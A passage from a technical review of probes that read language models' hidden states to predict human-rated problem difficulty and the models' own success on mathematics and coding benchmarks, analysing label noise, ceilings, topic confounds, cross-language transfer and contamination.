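The reason for the difference is less clear. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that models robustly encode what people find difficult, while signals about their own success are more fragile. But the regression on words, which uses no language model, also predicts human difficulty much better than it predicts success rates. Its advantage on human labels is larger than the probe's in all five rows. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the advantage is 0.25 for the regression and 0.23 for the probe.

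This suggests that human difficulty is easier to predict than the model's own failures from almost any description of the problem. A human label averages over many students, so individual peculiarities largely cancel out and the label depends mostly on the problem. A single model's results aren't averaged this way, so a particular habit or gap in its training may lead it to fail on one geometry problem and solve a very similar one. There may be no simple way to detect this from the problem's wording or the model's hidden state.

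Question length is an exception. The number of words correlates only weakly with both measures, at 0.15 with human difficulty and between 0.19 and 0.30 with the models' success rates.

A more flexible probe doesn't close the gap either. A small neural network predicting success rates scores 0.65 and 0.61 on the two Qwen models, about the same as the linear probe. On GPT-OSS it does worse at every reasoning level, and scores only 0.11 at the highest. These results don't rule out a nonlinear signal, because the network was trained on so few problems.

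### Could noisy labels explain the gap?

Success rates estimated from rollouts contain random errors that no probe can predict. If those errors were large enough, a probe would predict the estimates poorly even if the hidden states encoded the true success rates perfectly. We can calculate how large the errors would need to be.

Let $p$ be the model's true success rate on a problem, and $K$ the number of rollouts. The measured rates vary from problem to problem partly because $p$ varies and partly by luck. The share of the variance that comes from $p$ is the reliability of the labels:

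$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]/K}$$

The second term in the denominator is the average variance due to luck, and it shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. For example, suppose the true rates have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.12. Then $E[p^2] = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48$, so $E[p(1-p)] = 0.60 - 0.48 = 0.12$. The reliability is $0.12/(0.12+0.024) \approx 0.83$ with 5 rollouts and $0.12/(0.12+0.0024) \approx 0.98$ with 50.

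A perfect predictor of the true success rates would correlate with the measured rates at the square root of the reliability, which in this example is 0.91 with 5 rollouts and 0.99 with 50. The probes for the Qwen models reached only 0.64 with 50 rollouts, so sampling noise in the labels explains very little of the shortfall.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. For noise alone to reduce a correlation of 0.87 to 0.64, the reliability would have to be about 0.54. With 50 rollouts and a mean of 0.6, the true success rates would need a standard deviation of about 0.07, which would put most problems between 0.53 and 0.67. That range is implausibly narrow for a set that mixes problems for 13-year-olds with problems from elite tournaments. Noise in the human labels can only lower the human scores, so it can't explain why they are higher.

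Noise matters more for GPT-OSS, which had 5 rollouts. Dividing its score of 0.58 at low reasoning by 0.91 gives 0.64, the same as the Qwen models. So GPT-OSS may score lower than Qwen at this level only because Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled it less. The correction is rough because noisy labels also worsen the probe's training, but the corrected score is still well below the score of 0.84 for human labels.

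### Ceilings and ties

Success rates can also be hard to rank because many of them are equal. If a model solves two problems in all five rollouts, both get a label of 1.0, but a probe will almost never give them exactly the same prediction. Spearman's correlation counts the difference against the probe. When there are many problems and a share $f_i$ of them has each possible success rate, the highest score a probe without ties can reach is

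$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-\sum_i f_i^3}$$

Having only six possible values barely lowers the maximum, which would be 0.99 if the problems were spread evenly over them. It falls much further when one value dominates. At high reasoning, GPT-OSS gets 84% of the AMC problems right by majority vote. If it solved 75% of them in all five rollouts, with 5% of the problems at each of the other five values, the maximum would be only 0.76.

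A ceiling of this kind could therefore explain much of the low score of 0.40 at high reasoning, and some of the decline from low to high. Majority-vote accuracy is 60% at low reasoning and 78% at medium. The ceiling wouldn't explain all of the low score, since 0.40 is still well below 0.76.

Ties are a much weaker explanation for the Qwen models. They could lower a probe's score from 0.87 to 0.64 only if more than three quarters of the problems shared a single success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't list Qwen's accuracy on AMC, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gets 83% of problems right on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 34% on AIME. AMC includes AIME problems as well as easier ones, so the model's success rates on it are probably well spread out. If it always solved 30% of the problems and never solved 20%, with the rest spread thinly in between, the highest possible score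 would be 0.98.

The gap could still be an artefact of limited training data. Both probes learned from the same 640 problems, but a model's failures might follow a more complicated pattern than human difficulty and take more examples to learn. The MATH results are consistent with this. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on 6,000 MATH problems, and the probes predict GPT-OSS's majority-vote success with an AUROC of about 0.85 at every reasoning level, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 on AMC. But MATH has different problems, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between AMC and GSM8K. A better test would be to train both probes on 2,000 of the AMC problems and see whether the gap between them shrinks.

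### Which one predicts failure better?

So far, "better" has meant that a probe can recover the label more accurately. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether human difficulty or the model's own predicted success is the better guide to whether a model will fail, and there the ranking is reversed.

A logistic probe was trained to predict whether GPT-OSS's majority vote over five attempts would be correct on each AMC problem. Its AUROC was 0.79 at low reasoning, 0.74 at medium and 0.69 at high. Ranking the same problems by their human difficulty labels predicted the model's correctness less well than the probe did at all three levels.

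The human labels had an advantage in this comparison because they were the actual labels, not a probe's estimate of them, but the probe had been trained on GPT-OSS's successes and failures. A regression on words, trained on the same examples, reached 0.69, 0.65 and 0.63, so using the hidden states improves on the words by between 0.07 and 0.10.

The human difficulty label is less useful than the model's own failures, even though probes predict it with a correlation of 0.84 rather than 0.58. Predicting human difficulty accurately helps only to the extent that human difficulty predicts the model's failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that human difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 with a model's failures. A probe that predicted human difficulty perfectly would also have a correlation of 0.5 with those failures, which is lower than the 0.58 of an imperfect probe trained on the failures directly.

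The two kinds of difficulty overlap. The success-rate probe's predictions for GPT-OSS correlate with human difficulty at about 0.65 with low reasoning and 0.45 with high reasoning. A problem that needs long but routine casework might be too hard for many students under time pressure but easy for a model that can write 100,000 tokens. As a model solves more of these problems, human labels become less useful for predicting where it still fails.

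Lee and colleagues applied their difficulty probe to individual tokens and found that its scores differed substantially from the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. This suggests that a difficulty score shouldn't be used as a measure of a model's confidence. Their labels were GPT-4o's ratings, so the result doesn't compare human difficulty with the model's success.

### Predicting success from the question alone

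Researchers trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, before answering it, earlier than they built difficulty probes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers per question. For example, if 20 were correct, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added a new output to the model and trained it together with the whole network.

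After training on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) separated the questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. The same predictor reached 0.93 on simple arithmetic but only 0.62 on GSM8K. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, programming and sentence-completion tasks to the training data, which still contained no GSM8K problems, the GSM8K score rose to 0.75.

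These results don't show what a linear probe could read. Training changed the whole model, so it could have created the ability to predict success instead of revealing information that was already there. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided this by leaving the model unchanged. They took the hidden states at the last token of the question and averaged them separately for the questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

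$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The score for a new question is how far its hidden state lies along $w$. Unlike ridge or logistic regression, this method doesn't search for the best weights, so it has little room to fit noise. It also needs little data. A direction learned from 160 questions works fairly well, and one learned from 2,560 works as well as one learned from all 48,540. This suggests that the 640 AMC problems are a small but workable training set, although the evidence comes from trivia, a very different domain.

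Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, their answers had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64 on trivia.

A logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the meaning of a text, had no access to the models' activations. On new trivia questions it still beat the direction for five of the six models. It did worse on the city questions, at 0.66 to 0.71. Within a single dataset, a text embedding of the question can therefore be at least as informative as the model's own hidden state, and the hidden state's advantage appears only on a different kind of question.

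On GSM8K, the trivia direction performed close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the highest AUROC only to 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal doesn't transfer to mathematical reasoning and suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to separate directions.

This result can be read more narrowly. The same direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 on arithmetic problems such as 531 times 955, so arithmetic in general isn't the obstacle. The examples in the GSM8K prompt gave only a final number, with no working, and the models answered between 11% and 44% of the problems correctly. When the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested could write out their reasoning, they got 76% to 95% right by majority vote. The GSM8K labels in *No Answer Needed* therefore mostly measure whether a model can solve a multi-step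 problem without writing anything down.

The low scores were also measured with a direction learned on trivia. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned the direction from GSM8K, it classified 65% to 67% of new problems correctly. These percentages seem to give equal weight to solved and failed problems, because the trivia direction scores almost exactly 50% even for a model that fails nearly 90% of the time. If so, and if the problems' positions along the direction follow bell curves, the percentages correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.73, which is within the range Lugoloobi and colleagues found with logistic probes.

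Lugoloobi and colleagues explain differently why their probes do better. They summarise the earlier GSM8K result as about 0.6 to 0.7 and contrast their supervised probes with its "unsupervised directions". But the difference-of-means method also uses labels for which answers were correct. Training on the same dataset probably explains more of the improvement.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, used another method and found a similar difference between subjects. Their predictor is a two-layer neural network rather than a linear probe, and it reads the language model's final layer. They trained it on the hidden states at every token of the model's answers. At the last token, the target was whether the answer was correct. At each earlier token, the target was the predictor's own estimate at the next token. Over many answers, this training spreads information about the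 outcome back to the question. At test time, the predictor reads only the question.

They tried it on two models that handle both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The AUROC was 0.94 and 0.91 on MMBench, a set of questions about images, and 0.81 and 0.83 on commonsense questions, but only 0.67 and 0.68 on GSM8K. Other methods did no better on GSM8K. Sampling ten answers and checking how often they agreed gave 0.66 and 0.53, and asking the models directly whether the problem was difficult gave 0.50 and 0.38.

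Zhu and colleagues label a question easy only if the model answers it correctly in all three attempts, so the labels are noisy for questions the model usually solves. A question with a true success rate of 0.8 is labeled easy only 51% of the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). They report that raising the number of attempts from three to six barely changed their results on MMBench. This is only weak evidence that label noise isn't the main limit, because more attempts also make the label stricter. With six attempts, the same question would be labeled easy only 26% of the time.

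The GSM8K results from the four studies are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Predictor | Training data | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | whole model, retrained | trivia | 0.62 |
| Kadavath and colleagues | whole model, retrained | trivia and other tasks, no GSM8K | 0.75 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | difference of means | trivia | 0.50–0.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | two-layer network | GSM8K | 0.67–0.68 |
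| Lugoloobi and colleagues | logistic probe | GSM8K | 0.63–0.78 |

No method scores far above 0.75, even with GSM8K problems in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes also do worse on GSM8K than on MATH for every model they tested (for example, 0.78 against 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). Difficulty seems hard to predict on GSM8K whichever label is used, probably because the problems are so similar. The leaderboard-derived labels alone are therefore even less likely to explain the score of 0.58.

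Probes that predict a model's own success get some of their highest scores on programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predict whether at least one of five attempts will be correct with an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The regression on words gets 0.86 and 0.84. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the regression does slightly better than the probe, with 0.83 against 0.81.

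A predictor can reach a high AUROC by estimating how hard problems are for most models, without detecting anything specific to this one. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern in 2022, when they noted that their models might learn "how hard is this question in general?" and not whether they themselves could answer it. To check, they took two models of about equal ability but with different training data, and had each predict both its own results and the other's. Each was modestly better at predicting its own, which suggests that much of what such predictors learn is difficulty that the two models share.

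## Do the probes read difficulty, or wording, topic and familiarity?

A probe can rank problems by difficulty using anything in the hidden state that correlates with difficulty, even if it doesn't detect difficulty itself. Hard and easy mathematics problems differ in topic, notation and the contests they come from. Many have also been on the web for years with worked solutions, so a model may have seen them in training. Any of these factors could explain the high scores on AMC.

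The AMC subset is a particular worry because it combines contests that differ in style as well as difficulty. AMC 8 problems are often short stories about everyday objects. The AIME accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers, so when an answer is a fraction, the setters usually call it $m/n$, say that $m$ and $n$ are relatively prime positive integers, and ask for $m+n$. A probe that detected this wording could rank the problem as harder than nearly every AMC 8 problem, regardless of the rest of the text.

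Suppose a probe identified each problem's contest perfectly and predicted that contest's average difficulty. Its correlation with the labels would be the square root of the share of variance in difficulty that is between contests. If that share were 50%, the correlation would be 0.71. If it were 76%, the correlation would be 0.87, which is the best held-out score on AMC. Lugoloobi and colleagues report one correlation for all the contests together, so we don't know how well their probes rank problems within a contest.

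The same thing can happen with AUROC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studies probes that read a model's activations while it reasons, and splits their scores into comparisons within a problem and between problems. The formula works equally well for topics:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of solved–failed pairs in which both problems have the same topic. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, and a probe ranks pairs from different topics well (0.9) but ranks pairs from the same topic, such as two geometry problems, only at chance (0.5). Its AUROC is still a respectable $0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78$.

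### Control tasks

Researchers who probe language models for grammar have a standard check for misleading scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's accuracy depends on its ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given. A probe for parts of speech might just memorise a list of words and their labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe memorising that "walk" is a verb. To measure how much a probe can achieve that way, Hewitt and Liang give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

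This control relies on words that recur, but a mathematics problem normally appears only once in a dataset. If each problem had its own random difficulty, no probe could predict the difficulty of new problems, and the selectivity would equal the original score. Testing on held-out problems already rules out memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the original word-based control may be too trivial to resemble the real task, because the best model for it memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words.

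A control that shuffles labels within groups would be more useful here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning restore a correct answer when patched into a model. Hidden states from earlier in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions tend to work, but not which states at a given position do. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

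A researcher could shuffle the AMC difficulty labels among problems from the same contest and retrain the probe. The gap between the original probe's score and the retrained probe's score would show how much the original reads beyond which contest a problem came from. This test would need no new problems or rollouts.

### What the words alone predict

Lugoloobi and colleagues compare their probes with regressions on the text of the problem. The stronger of these, the regression on words mentioned earlier, uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs in a problem and gives less weight to words that occur in many problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues first reduce words to their dictionary forms and drop very common ones such as "the". The regression doesn't use word order or a language model.

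On AMC, the word-count baseline's correlations with human difficulty are 0.09 to 0.15 below those of the probes. The gap is 0.15 to 0.19 for the models' own success rates. For human difficulty with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the bell-curve approximation implies that the baseline ranks about 76% of problem pairs correctly and the probe about 84%. Guessing would get 50%, so word counts give roughly three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing. Length correlates only weakly with human difficulty, so the probe isn't just detecting long problems.

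The remaining margin may look small, but it can't be a restatement of what the word counts predict. A partial correlation measures this overlap. It removes from both the labels and the probe's predictions whatever the control variables can predict, then correlates what is left. Let $r$ be the probe's correlation with the labels, $R$ the correlation that the controls achieve by themselves, and $\pi$ the probe's partial correlation. The controls and the probe together explain a share $R^2 + (1-R^2)\pi^2$ of the variance. That can't be less than the share $r^2$ that the probe explains alone, so

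$$R^2 + (1-R^2)\,\pi^2 \;\ge\; r^2$$

Spearman correlations are ordinary correlations between ranks, so the inequality holds for them too. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, $r = 0.87$ and $R = 0.72$, which gives $\pi^2 \ge (0.757-0.518)/(1-0.518) \approx 0.50$. The probe's partial correlation with human difficulty, controlling for the word regression's predictions, is therefore at least 0.70. Across the five model settings, this lower bound ranges from 0.56 to 0.70 for human difficulty and from 0.32 to 0.49 for the models' own success rates.

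So the probes use a good deal of information that this regression misses, but that information could still be about topic. The regression learned from the same 640 problems as the probes, and it can't use a word that never occurred in them. A language model has learned from far more text that "circumcircle" and "cyclic quadrilateral" belong to the same part of geometry. Its hidden states could therefore identify the topic much better than word counts from 640 problems can.

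This handicap is smaller on MATH, where Lugoloobi and colleagues had 6,000 training problems. The word regression predicts success there with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78, only 0.06 to 0.08 below the probes. The number of words alone gives an AUROC of about 0.7 for the Qwen2.5-Math models. MATH has different labels as well as more data, so we can't infer from these results how a word regression with more training data would do on AMC.

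A fairer baseline would use embeddings from a separate language model, which can capture similarities in topic. In the trivia experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, such embeddings usually outperformed the model's own hidden states. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't include them in their AMC comparison.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) compares probes with text-only baselines, but for cognitive complexity rather than difficulty. Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained probes on four open-weight models to sort 1,128 educational questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. The probes reach about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, 62% for sentence embeddings and 16.7% for guessing. Question length did not differ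 significantly between the levels ($p = 0.053$).

That $p$-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so it is weak evidence that the lengths match. A bigger concern is that the questions come from two merged sources, students' queries from computer science courses and multiple-choice questions written for education. If some levels come mostly from one source, the probe could do well by recognising the source. The probes also reach 90% by layer 2 of 36 in Qwen and layer 4 of 32 in Llama, when the models have done little processing beyond the words themselves. A Bloom level also describes the type of task, not its difficulty. Recalling an obscure date can be harder than analysing a simple graph. The controls are worth copying, but we can conclude little about mathematics problems from the result.

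### Partial correlations with topic

In the revised version of their study, Lee and colleagues directly control for topic, prompt length and first-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. The labels are GPT-4o's ratings of DeepMath problems.

| Model | Probe | First-token entropy | Probe, controlling for entropy, length and topic |
|---|---|---|---|
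| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.291 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the partial correlations are all positive, and conclude that the probe captures information about difficulty beyond conventional measures of uncertainty. When they control for the probe instead, the correlation between entropy and difficulty is close to zero for DeepSeek's model (0.056) and Llama (−0.083), but 0.372 for Qwen.

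The size of the drop supports a less favourable reading, since most of what the probes predict can also be predicted from the three controls. Squaring the partial correlations shows that the probe explains only 1% of the variance left after the three controls for Qwen, 8% for Llama and 18% for DeepSeek's model.

Since all three controls enter at once, the table doesn't show directly which of them matters, but the inequality above sets a minimum on how much they explain together. For Qwen, the correlation can fall from 0.846 to a partial correlation of 0.100 only if the controls alone explain at least 71% of the variance in difficulty. That requires a correlation of at least 0.84, about as high as the probe's. The minimum correlation is 0.83 for DeepSeek's model and 0.80 for Llama.

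Entropy can't account for this. For Llama, it explains about 3% of the variance. For Qwen, Lee and colleagues' other figures imply that controlling for entropy alone would leave the probe with a partial correlation of about 0.79. The paper also lists correlations for "tokens", presumably prompt length, and the largest is 0.246. By elimination, topic must be the main explanation. If so, the topic of a DeepMath problem predicts GPT-4o's rating about as well as a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model does.

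That conclusion warrants caution for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues don't say how many topics they used. With many narrow topics and few problems in each, the controls would fit some of the noise in the ratings and seem to predict difficulty better than they do. Second, the token correlations look odd. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's version of it split text into tokens almost identically, so prompt length should correlate about equally with difficulty for both, yet the correlations are 0.002 and 0.246. Either the models were given different problems or the column measures something other than prompt length.

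Even if the figures are right, a low partial correlation doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of difficulty. Questions about algebraic topology are usually harder than questions about percentages, and controlling for topic removes this real difference in difficulty. It leaves only the differences between problems on the same topic, where GPT-4o's ratings may be mostly noise. If they are, a perfect representation of difficulty could still have a low partial correlation with them.

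The DeepMath probe does better within subjects on MATH500, whose levels don't come from GPT-4o. MATH divides its problems into seven subjects, such as geometry and number theory. For Qwen, the probe's average correlation within a subject is 0.492, compared with 0.467 across all 500 problems. The same figures are 0.220 and 0.246 for DeepSeek's model, and 0.430 and 0.410 for Llama. With about 70 problems per subject, these differences are small enough to be noise.

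Recognising the subject therefore doesn't measurably help the probes on MATH500. This is probably the best evidence that a difficulty probe can rank mathematics problems within a topic. But the seven subjects are broad. "Number theory" includes finding a remainder and proving that an equation has no integer solutions, so a probe could still be ranking narrower topics within each subject. The correlations are also modest. In distinguishing problems at levels 1 and 2 from those at levels 4 and 5, the Qwen probe has an AUROC of 0.775 and the DeepSeek probe 0.639.

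### Moving a probe to other problems

If a probe has learned associations peculiar to one dataset, it should fail on another. Two groups have used this argument, but their results are weak evidence that probes read difficulty. Lee and colleagues found that their DeepMath probe gives GSM8K problems low scores. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* reports that a probe trained to predict entropy gives higher values to AIME 2024 and 2025 problems and a set of AMC problems than to the hardest level of MATH500, and interprets this as a sign that the signal generalises. Both results compare whole benchmarks. AIME problems don't look like typical MATH problems, and GSM8K's school word problems look nothing like DeepMath's problems, so a probe that responded to style could produce the same pattern.

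Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a stronger test. They trained logistic probes on one dataset to predict each model's own success, then tested how well the probes ranked problems within another dataset. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | MATH, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
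| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The probes transfer well for the three Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe was trained only on GSM8K's school word problems, yet it predicts success on MATH with an AUROC of 0.79. The word regression reached 0.76 on the same model and dataset after training on MATH itself. GSM8K contains no geometry proofs or complex numbers, so the probe can't have learned from it which MATH topics are hard. It might have learned something simpler that both datasets share, such as how many quantities or conditions a problem has, but that would still be much closer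 to difficulty than a list of topics.

Probes transfer less reliably between datasets in the reasoning models. For DeepSeek's model, a probe trained on MATH performs close to chance on GSM8K. For GPT-OSS, probes trained on GSM8K score 0.18 to 0.31 lower on MATH than probes trained on MATH, though probes trained on MATH do well on GSM8K. Part of this gap is probably because GPT-OSS fails on only 6% to 10% of GSM8K problems, so the probes have few failures to learn from.

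Lugoloobi and colleagues also list transfer scores for the AIME, but these mean very little because they come from the 30 problems of 2025, and Qwen2.5-1.5B solves only one of them by majority vote. A probe trained on GSM8K has an AUROC of 1.00 because it happened to give that one problem its highest score. The researchers didn't test transfer between mathematics and programming.

### Twenty-one languages

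Translation changes almost every word of a problem but leaves its difficulty about the same. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli and colleagues used this to test whether a probe depends on wording. They trained ridge probes on AMC problems in one language and tested them in another, with 420 combinations across 21 languages. They split the problems once, before training, so no test problem appeared in the training data in any language.

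| Model | Correlation, same language | Correlation, other language | Best layer, same language | Best layer, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 30 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 23 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 14 | 9 |

The average loss from changing the language is only 0.03 to 0.07. The layers are averages of the best layer for each combination, and they show that earlier layers transfer better. When Civelli and colleagues instead used the layer that was best within a language, the cross-language correlation fell by 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.19 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.06 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.11 for Qwen3-8B. Same-language probes, however, work nearly as well at the earlier layers.

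Civelli and colleagues conclude that models form a language-independent estimate of difficulty in shallow layers and make it specific to each language in deep layers. In Qwen3-8B, however, both of the best layers are in the first half of the network, so the "deep" one is deep only in comparison with the other.

COMET-Kiwi, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored most languages above 0.75, with Swahili the lowest. The scores aren't calibrated to any absolute standard, but poor translations would make transfer harder, so they can't explain why transfer works so well.

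The experiment rules out an explanation based on English words. If a probe had learned to associate "relatively prime" with hard problems, that association wouldn't help it predict difficulty in Korean. The published abstract makthe stronger claim that difficulty is a signal "not tied to surface meaning", which the experiment doesn't establish. A translated geometry problem is still about geometry and keeps its numbers, formulas and variable names, so the AIME's request for $m+n$ is still recognisable in Swahili. If models represent topics in a form that languages share, a probe that read only topic would also transfer between languages, and would probably transfer best from the same early layers.

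Civelli and colleagues could measure how much notation contributes by training a regression on only the numbers and symbols, which need no translation. Topic is harder to remove because it is the same in every language version of a problem.

### Problems the model may have seen

Familiarity could raise a success probe's score. A model will usually solve problems whose answers it has memorised, so a probe that detects recognition will predict success. The score would reflect real predictive accuracy, but it would drop on new problems.

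Familiarity could also help a probe for human difficulty. Discussion sites usually title an AMC problem with its year, contest and number, and the problems within a contest run roughly from easy to hard. A model that recognised a problem as number 24 on an AMC 12 could tell from the number that it is hard, without estimating what solving it involves. Translating the problem doesn't rule this out, since a model may recognise a famous problem in another language.

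Lee and colleagues say they chose DeepMath partly because it came out after Qwen2.5, which reduces the risk that the model had trained on it. Qwen2.5 is therefore unlikely to have seen GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, but most of the problems had first appeared on Math Stack Exchange. The model could easily have seen a question there along with its answers, and the number and length of those answers may indicate how difficult the question is.

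Lugoloobi and colleagues split the LiveCodeBench problems by each model's release date to control for contamination, so memorised solutions can't easily explain the AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They list only one set of split sizes, though the models came out at different times, so it isn't clear which problems each model was tested on. The date split applies to predicting the models' own success, not human difficulty, and it doesn't rule out wording, since the word regression does nearly as well on the same problems.

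The 2025 AIME problems were also new to the Qwen2.5 models, but there are too few of them to test a probe, as the transfer scores showed.

### What a better test would need

A better test has to compare problems on the same topic. Leaving a topic out of the training data tests something different, as the planning experiments in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* illustrate. The study covers eight kinds of planning task and gives each problem two difficulty scores, one for local reasoning about actions and one for searching through possible states. It trains probes on seven tasks and tests them on the eighth. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

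| Predictor | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden state, after removing structural counts | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Structural counts only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Task identity only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Hidden state, shuffled labels | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The structural counts are four simple properties of each problem, including the number of available actions and the length of the plan. The hidden states predict difficulty best, but their advantage over task identity is less impressive than it seems, because a regression on task identity has no information about a task it never trained on and can only predict a constant. Compared with that constant, the probe lowers the error by 18% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. Removing the structural counts eliminates about two thirds of the improvement for the larger model.

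The tasks also differ widely in average difficulty, from −3.17 to 3.63 on one of the two scores. A probe could lower its error by correctly predicting that the eighth task is hard, without being able to rank the problems in it. The researchers also chose the layer by its error on the left-out tasks, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The experiment shows that the signal isn't confined to the tasks in the training data, but it doesn't hold the task fixed.

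A test could control for wording by including problems that look easier or harder than they are. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a set of 220 queries with misleading wording, designed to fool probes that predict which capabilities a request needs. On these queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identify the targeted requirement 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that use short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

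Mathematics has many suitable pairs. Counting the ways to cover a 2-by-10 board with dominoes is a standard exercise, and the answer is 89. For an 8-by-8 board the answer is 12,988,816, and finding it by hand requires advanced methods. Only the numbers differ, so a probe that reads topic or style should give the two problems nearly the same score. A probe might still associate larger boards with harder problems, so the set would also need pairs in which larger numbers don't make the problem harder.

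The problems would have to be newer than the model's training data and have solve rates from people. The AMC could supply some, but an AMC 10 or 12 has only 25 problems, and a correlation from 25 problems has a standard error of about 0.2. Pooling the within-contest results from 400 problems would reduce it to about 0.05, but that would take several years of contests. Codeforces is more practical because it runs new contests throughout the year, rates each problem from contestants' results and tags it by topic. A researcher could take problems published after a model's release, compute the correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings within each tag and contest division, and compare it with the correlation for a regression on text embeddings trained on the same older problems as the probe.

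## What happens to the signal when models are trained to reason or think longer?

Probes can read human-labelled difficulty about as well after a model is trained to reason as before. The signal for the model's own success sometimes weakens, but the average Lugoloobi and colleagues report for this depends mostly on a test set of 30 contest problems.

### Probing a model during reinforcement learning

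Lugoloobi and Russell tracked both human-labelled and leaderboard-derived difficulty while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. In this method, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem and a program checks them, giving a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

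If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score $+0.75$ and the wrong ones $-0.25$. The training step makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more probable and those in answers with negative scores less probable. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The original method also divides by the spread of the rewards. Lugoloobi and Russell follow a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't.)

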